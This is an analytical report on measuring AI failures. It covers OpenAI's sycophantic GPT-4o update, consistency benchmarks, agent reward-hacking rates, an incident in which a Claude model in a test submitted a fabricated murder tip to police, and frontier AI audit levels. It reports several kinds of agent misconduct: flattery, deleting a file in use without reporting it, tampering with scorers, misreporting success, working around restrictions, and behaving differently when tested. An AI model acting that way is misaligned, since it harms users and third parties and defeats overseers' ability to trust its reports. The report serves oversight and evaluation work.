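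Suppose, for example, that a user plans to quit their job to sell a product that nobody seems to want. The model can answer frankly or flatter them.

| | Main reward | Users' thumbs | Total with thumbs at 20% | Total with thumbs at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank reply | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering reply | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the frank reply when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count for 20% of the total score, but switches to the flattering one once they count for more than a third. The switch raises the model's approval rating from 0.50 to 0.90 and lowers its score on everything else from 0.80 to 0.60.

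The live trial was poorly suited to catching this because it also relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with users' preferences between responses and how much they used the product. A rise in thumbs-up ratings is unsurprising when OpenAI has trained the model to get more of them.

User approval is still a useful signal for most purposes. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula fixed will be annoyed if it doesn't work, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Approval becomes misleading when people would rather hear something that isn't true.

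Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes experimental evidence for this from a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 AI models real requests for advice and compared the replies with human ones. People endorsed what the user had done 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. The team also ran experiments with 2,405 participants. Those who talked to a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more, although it was less trustworthy, and were keener to use it again.

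OpenAI's explanation of its own update is less certain. The company called the explanation an "early assessment" and published no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal. The explanation is plausible and unflattering to the company, but outsiders can't check it.

### Technical, organisational and societal failures

The technical failure was the missing measurement. More maths questions, or a larger trial with the same thumbs, wouldn't have fixed it.

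The organisational failure was in how OpenAI weighed its evidence. Before launch, it knew that some testers were uneasy and considered whether to hold back the update on subjective doubts alone. It launched because the trial users were positive, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

A vague doubt is weak evidence that an update is bad, even if it looks convincing in hindsight. Suppose 5 updates in 100 are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. They would doubt 4 bad updates and 19 good ones, so only about 17% of their doubts would be justified, and a company that cancelled every update they doubted would mostly cancel good ones.

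But instead of cancelling the update or launching it right away, OpenAI could have waited a week and asked the testers to collect the replies that bothered them. Somebody might then have noticed what the replies had in common, and the company could have turned them into a test. Briefly delaying a change to ChatGPT's personality would have done very little harm.

The societal failure concerned who was using ChatGPT, and how many of them there were. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account that it published first, puts the number at 500 million people a week. If one in 10,000 of them had a seriously harmful conversation, that would be 50,000 people. In a trial with 20,000 users it would be two, and their ratings would vanish in the average. They might even have clicked thumbs-up. (These rates are invented, since OpenAI published neither the size of its trial nor an estimate of how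 many people the update harmed.)

The same reply can also be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Telling users to trust their instincts is fine when they are choosing a sofa, but it could harm them when they are deciding whether to stop their medication. OpenAI admitted that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that this hadn't been a primary focus of its safety work.

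### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with personality, reliability, deception and false statements block a launch. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and to announce even subtle changes. It hadn't announced the April update because it expected the changes to be minor.

The most important promise was to block launches on the basis of testers' judgement or indirect measurements, even when the live trial looks good. This changes how launches are decided as well as which tests are run. It is also the hardest promise for outsiders to verify, because they don't hear about the doubts testers raise.

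Some of the other remedies are less convincing. OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is better than relying on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single replies. But participants in the *Science* study wanted to return to the AI that flattered them, so people may stay satisfied for a long time with an assistant that is bad for them. OpenAI also wanted to let users choose between several personalities, and some would presumably choose a flattering one. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix, and that fully solving the problem would take substantial changes to how companies train their models.

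### Sycophancy scores since the incident

OpenAI published sycophancy scores in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a safety report on its next major model. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that could prompt sycophantic replies, and lower scores were better. The most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052, and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

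These results are good evidence of improvement, especially the live figures. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so some of the offline gain could come from the model learning to avoid what the grader penalises. The live figures are relative, so without knowing how common sycophancy was before, readers can't tell how much is left. OpenAI also gave no score for the withdrawn update, so readers can't tell whether the new test could have caught it.

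OpenAI's 2026 reports contain less about sycophancy. *GPT-5.6* (2026), on the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August, has no section on it, and neither do the safety, health and alignment chapters of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September. OpenAI may still run its sycophancy test privately. Both reports cover long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a second AI plays a difficult user and every reply counts towards the score. The August results below give the share of replies that broke no safety policy.

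| | Previous default model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Such tests address what worried people in April 2025 more closely than a maths benchmark does, but a model could do well on them and still praise bad business plans.

Anthropic, a rival company, studied conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. According to an excerpt from the study that Willison quoted in May 2026, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A launch test that reported only the overall rate would not show the higher rates on these two subjects, where people are perhaps least able to check the advice.

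In June 2026 Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with an earlier model, while "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising, had become slightly more common. Measuring both makes sense because a model that criticised everything would get a perfect score for avoiding sycophancy. Anthropic also found that the model's internal workings could largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on behaviour, but if a model behaved better whenever it detected a test, its launch scores would be too high.

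OpenAI's 0.052 and Anthropic's 9% aren't meaningfully comparable, because the first is a score on messages chosen to cause trouble and the second is a share of real conversations. Academic tests also measure different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, another how often it repeats the user's opinions on subjects such as politics, and the third how far it goes to protect the user's self-image. A model could do well on the first and still flatter users about their writing.

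Test results can also differ greatly between the ordinary chat window and the API, the connection that software uses and that researchers nearly always test. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found this difference in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, run through both interfaces with ChatGPT's GPT-4o and GPT-5 versions. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the chat window, which supports OpenAI's claim of progress, though 56 conversations is a small sample for two models and two interfaces.

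In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский reports on a Stanford review of how known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had got worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep making their models more agreeable, since people dislike unpleasant ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes mostly negative reactions to a model that OpenAI released in November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". The April 2025 update was also meant to improve ChatGPT's personality. But a *Nature* paper cited in *Pander Score* (2026) reports that training models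 to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### Whether the launch gate was at fault

OpenAI's most concrete remedy was to add another launch test. This suggests that the problem was which tests it ran, not that it reduced the results to a yes or no. When a model does perfectly on every test for some property, Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, "either you should presume property [X] or you needed better tests".

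That argument is mostly right. OpenAI had to either launch the update or not, and more detailed grades wouldn't have helped. A trustworthiness profile with separate ratings for maths, coding, safety and user approval would have had no row for sycophancy, so the update would have looked good on all of them.

Adding a test after each failure only protects against faults that somebody has already noticed. A slower launch also gives some protection against faults nobody has noticed yet. OpenAI went from a small trial to all of its users in two days. If it had stopped at 5% until the following week, about 25 million people would have had the flattering version instead of 500 million, and there would still have been plenty of users to report the problem.

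Whether a launch gate works also depends on how the company responds to a bad result. In the August 2026 tests, the share of replies about self-harm that broke policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, an increase OpenAI acknowledged was statistically significant. It launched the model anyway because it had seen no increase in bad replies in live trials, and said it would keep monitoring.

This was a better reason than OpenAI had in April 2025, because it was now looking at bad replies as well as approval. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, so nobody should expect a 9.9% failure rate in ordinary use. But a live trial can easily miss a rare problem. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns self-harm, and the share of those that go wrong rises from 1% to 3%. In a trial of a million conversations, the number that go wrong would rise from about one to about three, which could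 be chance. OpenAI didn't report how many conversations its trial covered, so outsiders can't tell whether the trial's good result justified discounting the test's bad one.

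## How often models fail: repeated tests and a real incident in 2026

A trial like the one before the GPT-4o launch can miss a rare problem partly because a language model doesn't behave the same way every time. To write a reply, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, then repeats the process for the next. A different pick early on can lead to a different answer, or to a different action if the model is an agent, meaning it acts for itself by running commands or filling in web forms.

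Such a model therefore has a failure rate, the share of runs that go wrong. Suppose the bank uses a language model to read the payslips that mortgage applicants photograph, and the model misreads 1 in 10. It will pass a single-payslip test 90% of the time. A model that misreads 1 in 100 will pass 99% of the time, so one pass hardly helps the bank tell them apart. The bank has to run the test many times and decide how many failures it can accept.

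### How Humanity's First Exam scores consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three variants with small changes, such as different names or a different layout.

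The researchers, who work at Google, asked each question six times. The usual score is the share of tries that are correct. Their consistency score is the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six are all correct. If a model got five of the six right, only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four tries avoid the wrong answer, so the chance is 5/15.

| Correct tries out of six | Single-try accuracy | Chance that four drawn tries are all correct |
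|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 7% |
| 3 or fewer | 50% or less | 0% |

They then multiplied the results for the four questions in a family, which gives the chance that all 16 answers are right. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 tries at a family has 96% accuracy on that family but a consistency score of 33%. The overall score is the average across the 136 families.

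| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged only 86% for consistency. Small differences in accuracy also become large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29 points behind on consistency. (A refusal counts as a failure, and Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% without its refusals and a few answers that ran out of space. A bank would usually prefer a refusal to a wrong salary.)

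### Mistakes that repeat

If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, the chance of 16 right answers in a row is 0.97^16, or about 61%. The top models were more consistent than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of questions and all four right on 97.5%. Nearly all of its mistakes are therefore on the roughly 2% of questions that it almost always gets wrong, so asking it again wouldn't help.

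Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because the models get at least one answer right in almost every family. This standard is generous, since a model needs only one correct answer out of 16, which can be to the easiest of the four questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. But some evidence does support the researchers' conclusion. When one of the top 12 models made a mistake on a question in a family, it usually answered the other three correctly every time, which suggests that it had the general skill and that some detail of the question caused the error.

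Different companies' models also tend to get the same details wrong. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three. So if the bank has a second model check the first one's reading of a payslip, it can't assume the second will catch the first one's mistakes.

The payslip reader would depend on visual perception, a weak area that accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the study. More reasoning doesn't help much with these errors. When the researchers reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasons before answering, its consistency fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions. The deployer usually chooses this setting and can save money by lowering it, but a company that does so after testing no longer knows the model's failure rate.

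These rates do not apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier panel had failed.

People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people answered the original question in each family without a calculator, and the benchmark includes only families where at least three of them got it right. They still got 9% of the remaining questions wrong, a higher error rate than any of the top five models had on the full benchmark. Each person answered only once, so how consistently people would answer is unknown, and 86% may be higher than most people would score.

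### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Researchers call this reward hacking, which NIST explains as AI systems finding and exploiting loopholes in the tasks people give them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Tampering with the software that scores the task also counts as cheating.

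The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Scores for the 20 models tested ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% and Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%.

Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios and keep them private so that they stay out of training data. This is sensible, but outsiders therefore can't judge how typical the scenarios are of real work. They aren't a random sample of what people ask agents to do.

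The scenarios cover 11 environments, and according to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. The 25 scenarios can't all have had exactly five runs, presumably because some came in several variants. Five runs each would make 125 runs per model, which can't produce the published score of 62.8%, because 78 cases of cheating would be 62.4% and 79 would be 63.2%.

The small number of runs leaves a lot of uncertainty. Gray Swan estimates that Claude Opus 5.5 cheats in between 1.2% and 7.8% of runs. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too big to be due to chance, but the exact order of the models near the top could easily be.

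### What a rate of 0.8% means over many runs

If each run independently has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Applying this formula to three of Gray Swan's scores gives the following chances.

| Cheating rate | At least one cheat in 10 runs | At least one cheat in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 8% | 55% |
| 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 34% | 98% |
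| 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even the best agent in the test would therefore be more likely than not to cheat at least once in 100 runs. A bank that uses an agent 100 times a day can't assume the agent will never cheat, so the bank needs a way to notice and undo the damage.

By the same formula, a clean record proves little. Suppose the bank runs its own test 25 times and sees no cheating. An agent that cheats 11.3% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 25 runs without cheating, so at 95% confidence the bank can rule out only rates above about 11%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives an approximate limit, in this case 12%. To rule out a rate above 0.8%, the bank would need about 373 clean runs.

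Detecting a bad agent takes far fewer runs. An agent that cheats 62.8% of the time has about a 95% chance of being caught within three runs, if someone checks them properly.

### Why runs may not be independent

The 55% figure assumes that each run is independent and has the same chance of failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on *Humanity's First Exam* show why that assumption may not hold. Its average cheating rate of 0.8% could mean a 0.8% chance in each of the 25 scenarios, or a 20% chance in one scenario and none in the other 24.

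Suppose a company gives the agent the same kind of task 100 times, and that task is equally likely to resemble any of the 25 scenarios. If the risk is spread evenly across the scenarios, the chance of at least one cheat is 55%. If the risk is all in one scenario, the chance is only about 4%, but a company with that task should expect about 20 cheats. The average score is the same in both cases, so Gray Swan's results for separate environments would be more useful to a buyer, provided one of the environments resembles the buyer's own.

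Agents that work together can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a cheat they had seen even when it was labelled "rejected". A test that runs each agent alone would miss this. A company with 100 connected agents could easily go from no cheating to a great deal of it after one bad run.

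### Why test rates aren't real-world rates

A test for cheating has to give the agent some way to cheat. Ordinary work may offer more or fewer opportunities, and the rate of cheating will change accordingly.

The failure rate can also change a lot with the wording of the prompt. In a small experiment in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told one of OpenAI's Astra models that he was testing "your ability" to play chess, with a chess program available on the same computer. The model used the program in all 20 runs. When Hoang added a definition of the model's own ability as what it could work out for itself, the model used the program in none of 5 runs. Zero out of 5 is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, but that is still far below the rate in the first 20 runs. It's also debatable whether those first runs were cheating, since tools could reasonably count among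 the abilities of a model built to use them.

The measured rate also depends on who checks and what they count. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and contrasts this with an earlier NIST audit that found it in 0.3% of the logs from one such benchmark. Part of that gap could exist because the audit counted all logs and the paper counted only successful runs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that detection usually relies on human inspection or an AI judge, and that both can be unreliable. Such errors matter most for models that rarely cheat, because a judge that wrongly flagged 1 run in 125 would give a model a cheating rate of 0.8% even if it never cheated.

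Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which can make their failure rates look too low. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports such signs in Claude Opus 4.6.

Records of real use avoid some of these problems. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. The 2% rate is closer to what a customer would experience than a score on invented scenarios. But the sessions came from one public dataset and from the agents used at Transluce, Zhang's organisation, so the rate could be quite different at a bank.

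### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on Claude's actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

Claude's task was to devise example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that Claude filled out a form there indicating that it might have information about one of the murders. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*,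 describes the submission as an invented eyewitness account.

The test's designers deserve some of the blame. An agent that has to invent tasks on random pages will eventually reach one with a form. On a site that collects tips about murders, the obvious task is to send a tip. Still, nobody had told the model to make up evidence. A check that recorded only whether the agent finished its task could have scored this run as a success.

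Anderson mentions another case in which Claude went too far. On a government website that Anthropic didn't name, it submitted forms when it should have stopped before that step. Anthropic found that in most of the cases in its report, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

A failure rate can't be calculated from these cases without knowing how many pages the model visited and how many of them had a form it could misuse. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has the same limitation, since it lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions but doesn't count the runs in which they didn't. Unlike a percentage from invented scenarios, incidents show that something can happen and what it looks like when it does.

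### The 81 days before the police knew

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it, closer to three months than the two described in press reports. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

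This was an organisational failure, separate from the model's failure. Millions of people were using OpenAI's GPT-4o update, so the company learned within days that it was flattering them. Anthropic's test had no users who could complain, and the police had no reason to suspect that the tip came from an AI company.

Anthropic was already checking its tests for problems that summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks a model when it tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets access to the internet. The company also searched the records of recent tests for such escapes. Neither check was well suited to catching the tip, because this test involved live web pages by design and the model could reach the police site without escaping.

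Searching records after the fact is also a huge job. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to review some earlier, more serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Even if only one run in a million led to a harmful act on somebody else's website, 481 million runs would produce about 481 such acts, and a company would find them only if it had thought to search for that kind of act.

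A simpler safeguard would have been to require a person's approval before a model could submit any form to a real website. This would have slowed the test, but nobody would have had to predict what the model might write.

### What it cost people outside the company

Anthropic considered the impact of the incidents minimal. This fairly describes the outcome of the Philadelphia tip, because the tip was marked as spam and there is no report that detectives spent time on it or that it led them to suspect anyone.

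The police saw it differently, pointing out that their cases "involve real victims, grieving families", as Fortune reports. They also complained that Anthropic hadn't told them for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). If the tip had been a little more convincing, detectives could have questioned somebody because of it, or spent much of those 81 days on a witness who didn't exist.

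So the impact was low more because of the spam label than because of anything Anthropic did. The police never agreed to take part in the test. A bank that buys an agent accepts some risk in return for cheaper work, but the police and the victim's family got nothing in return. A measure of failure that covers only effects on the developer and its customers would leave out both the police and the family.

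Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This should stop its tests from harming strangers, and it is probably the right decision until the company has better controls. But it also makes the tests less realistic. Customers will still use Claude on the live internet, where real people read the forms it fills in, and an agent may fail at a different rate there than on copies of websites.

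## Grading the checks on AI companies

Much of what the public knows about the false tip in Philadelphia comes from Anthropic, which investigated its own tests and chose when to report the results. An outside auditor could check whether such an investigation was thorough, but audits vary too, so readers need to know how thorough an audit was as well as what it concluded.

Suppose one AI company in five has a serious hidden safety problem. A quick audit finds 30% of such problems, a thorough one finds 90%, and neither raises false alarms. If either audit found nothing, the auditor would write "we found no serious problems". After this report from the quick audit, the chance of a hidden problem falls only from 20% to 0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8), or about 15%. After the same report from the thorough audit, it falls to about 2%.

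### Assurance levels in computer security

The Common Criteria, an international scheme, has graded the thoroughness of computer security checks since the 1990s. Its Evaluation Assurance Levels run from 1 to 7. *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a University of Texas lecture, describes them as measures of how carefully the developer built a product and how rigorously a laboratory evaluated it. According to the lecture, a level 2 evaluation costs $100,000 to $170,000 and takes four to six months, while a level 4 evaluation costs $300,000 to $750,000 and takes one to two years. From level 5 up, the developer must have designed the product using formal mathematical methods.

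*Common Criteria*, an early introduction to the scheme, explains that buyers can choose the assurance level independently of the security functions they want. Suppose one firewall is certified at level 4 only for blocking traffic from a list of addresses, and another is certified at level 2 for doing that and detecting intruders. The laboratory has seen more evidence that the first firewall works as claimed, but the second may protect a bank better. The Texas lecture also warns that certification doesn't mean a product is suitable or secure.

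### Four levels for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) proposes a similar scale for companies that develop the most capable AI models. Many of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but would also benefit from more of it.

Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry good practice. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

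| Level | Time | Access | Example of a conclusion | What could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through an API, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
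| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
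| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for anything they can't test themselves. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered, and they check that the model they tested is the one customers get. This is enough to catch sloppy practices, such as reporting only the best test results, but not a company determined to lie. AAL-3 would catch most concealment, though Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 draws on arms control and could let the US and China verify each other's promises about AI.

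As with firewalls, a high level reflects confidence in the assessment, not the quality of what was assessed. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January, they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits were not yet possible, but they thought AAL-3 might be in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

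### Why the company needs an audit as well as the model

Claude sent the false tip to the police during an internal test. An auditor who examined only the version customers use could have reported on it fairly without learning about that test or the 81 days Anthropic took to tell the police.

An audit can be right about what it examined but misleading about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

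- The auditor examines the company's best-known product, while a riskier model is running elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit, so the results no longer apply.
- Each part of a system is safe, but the parts are dangerous together.
- The public product is secure, but the model behind it isn't. A thief who copies the model can run it without the safeguards.

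To avoid these errors, auditors would look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. They would count the hardware because a company that can't account for its computers might be using them to train a model the auditors don't know about. Governance includes who can stop a launch and whether staff skip steps they should take. In the GPT-4o case, tests of the model could have revealed the flattery, but auditors would have needed interviews or internal records to learn that some testers were uneasy and that OpenAI launched the update anyway.

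Governance is harder to test than a model. An auditor can run the same prompt a thousand times, but employees may be on their best behaviour in an interview. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

### Letter grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies without needing their permission. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. In the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies from A+ to F in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators.

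| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
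| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers decided how to weight the indicators within each domain, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

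Averaging the grades hides how low the worst ones are. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for existential safety, and the D+ is more relevant to a reader who cares mostly about losing control of AI. If each company's overall grade were its lowest grade, six of the nine companies would fail instead of three, and Anthropic and OpenAI would tie.

Converting scores to letters also hides detail. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, raising about three of those 42 grades by one notch would have prevented the drop. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 points, even though Alibaba Cloud's letter grades are at least as good in every domain. Rounding within the domains probably explains this. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't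 tell whether the reviewers behind a C agreed or differed widely.

A bigger limitation is that the Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. It has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it acknowledges that it can struggle to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Some indicators also measure agreement with a policy position, such as whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it's safe. A company could reject that statement and still test its models well.

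The Index grades companies' practices on the basis of fairly shallow checking, while an assurance level describes only the checking. Ideally a reader would have both. One big advantage of the Index over an audit is that a company can't avoid a bad grade by refusing to take part.

The reviewers also found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, which suggests that audits like those at AAL-2 were still rare in mid-2026. Developers paid some of the outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of one model finished only after the company had been using it widely internally.

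### Too few auditors and no agreed standards

Britain wants to build an industry that checks AI systems. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and valued the market at about £1 billion in 2024. It thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI came down. But independent assessors made up a relatively small part of the market. The practical obstacles concern standards, skills, access to information and professional oversight of the assessors.

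All four are especially serious for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed auditing criteria, so two auditors could examine the same company and apply different tests. They estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier models. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff. Access usually depends on confidential contracts that each company negotiates separately. AI has no equivalent of the US board that Congress created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal.

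Progress since the roadmap has been modest. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, a professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The consortium could help to establish AI assurance as a profession, but it is not a regulator with the power to strike off bad auditors.

Evaluators have moved a little faster on standards. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, which is voluntary, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payments that depend on the result.

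### Who pays the auditor

The hope of repeat business gives auditors of AI companies a reason to be lenient, as it does the EU's inspectors and New York's hiring auditors. Frontier developers also control access to their next model, which an auditor may value more than the fee.

Brundage and colleagues largely accept this objection. They cite "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, and want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Under their proposal, lead auditors couldn't directly own shares in a company they audit, and auditors would avoid depending too heavily on one client. Other industries often define that as getting more than 10% or 15% of fees from a single client. Staying below such a limit is difficult with so few frontier developers. An auditor whose only clients were the nine companies in the Index would get 11% of its income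 from each if they all paid the same.

A better solution is for someone else to pay the auditors. Insurers could do it, because they lose money if an auditor overlooks a risk. A regulator could also pay auditors from a levy on the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on which works best, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

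The AAL scale requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, but only at AAL-3 and above. Auditors can reach the lower levels soonest, so companies can pay for their own first audits. That may be unavoidable in a new industry, but it means the first audits will be the ones that most need independent scrutiny.

### When a level becomes a selling point

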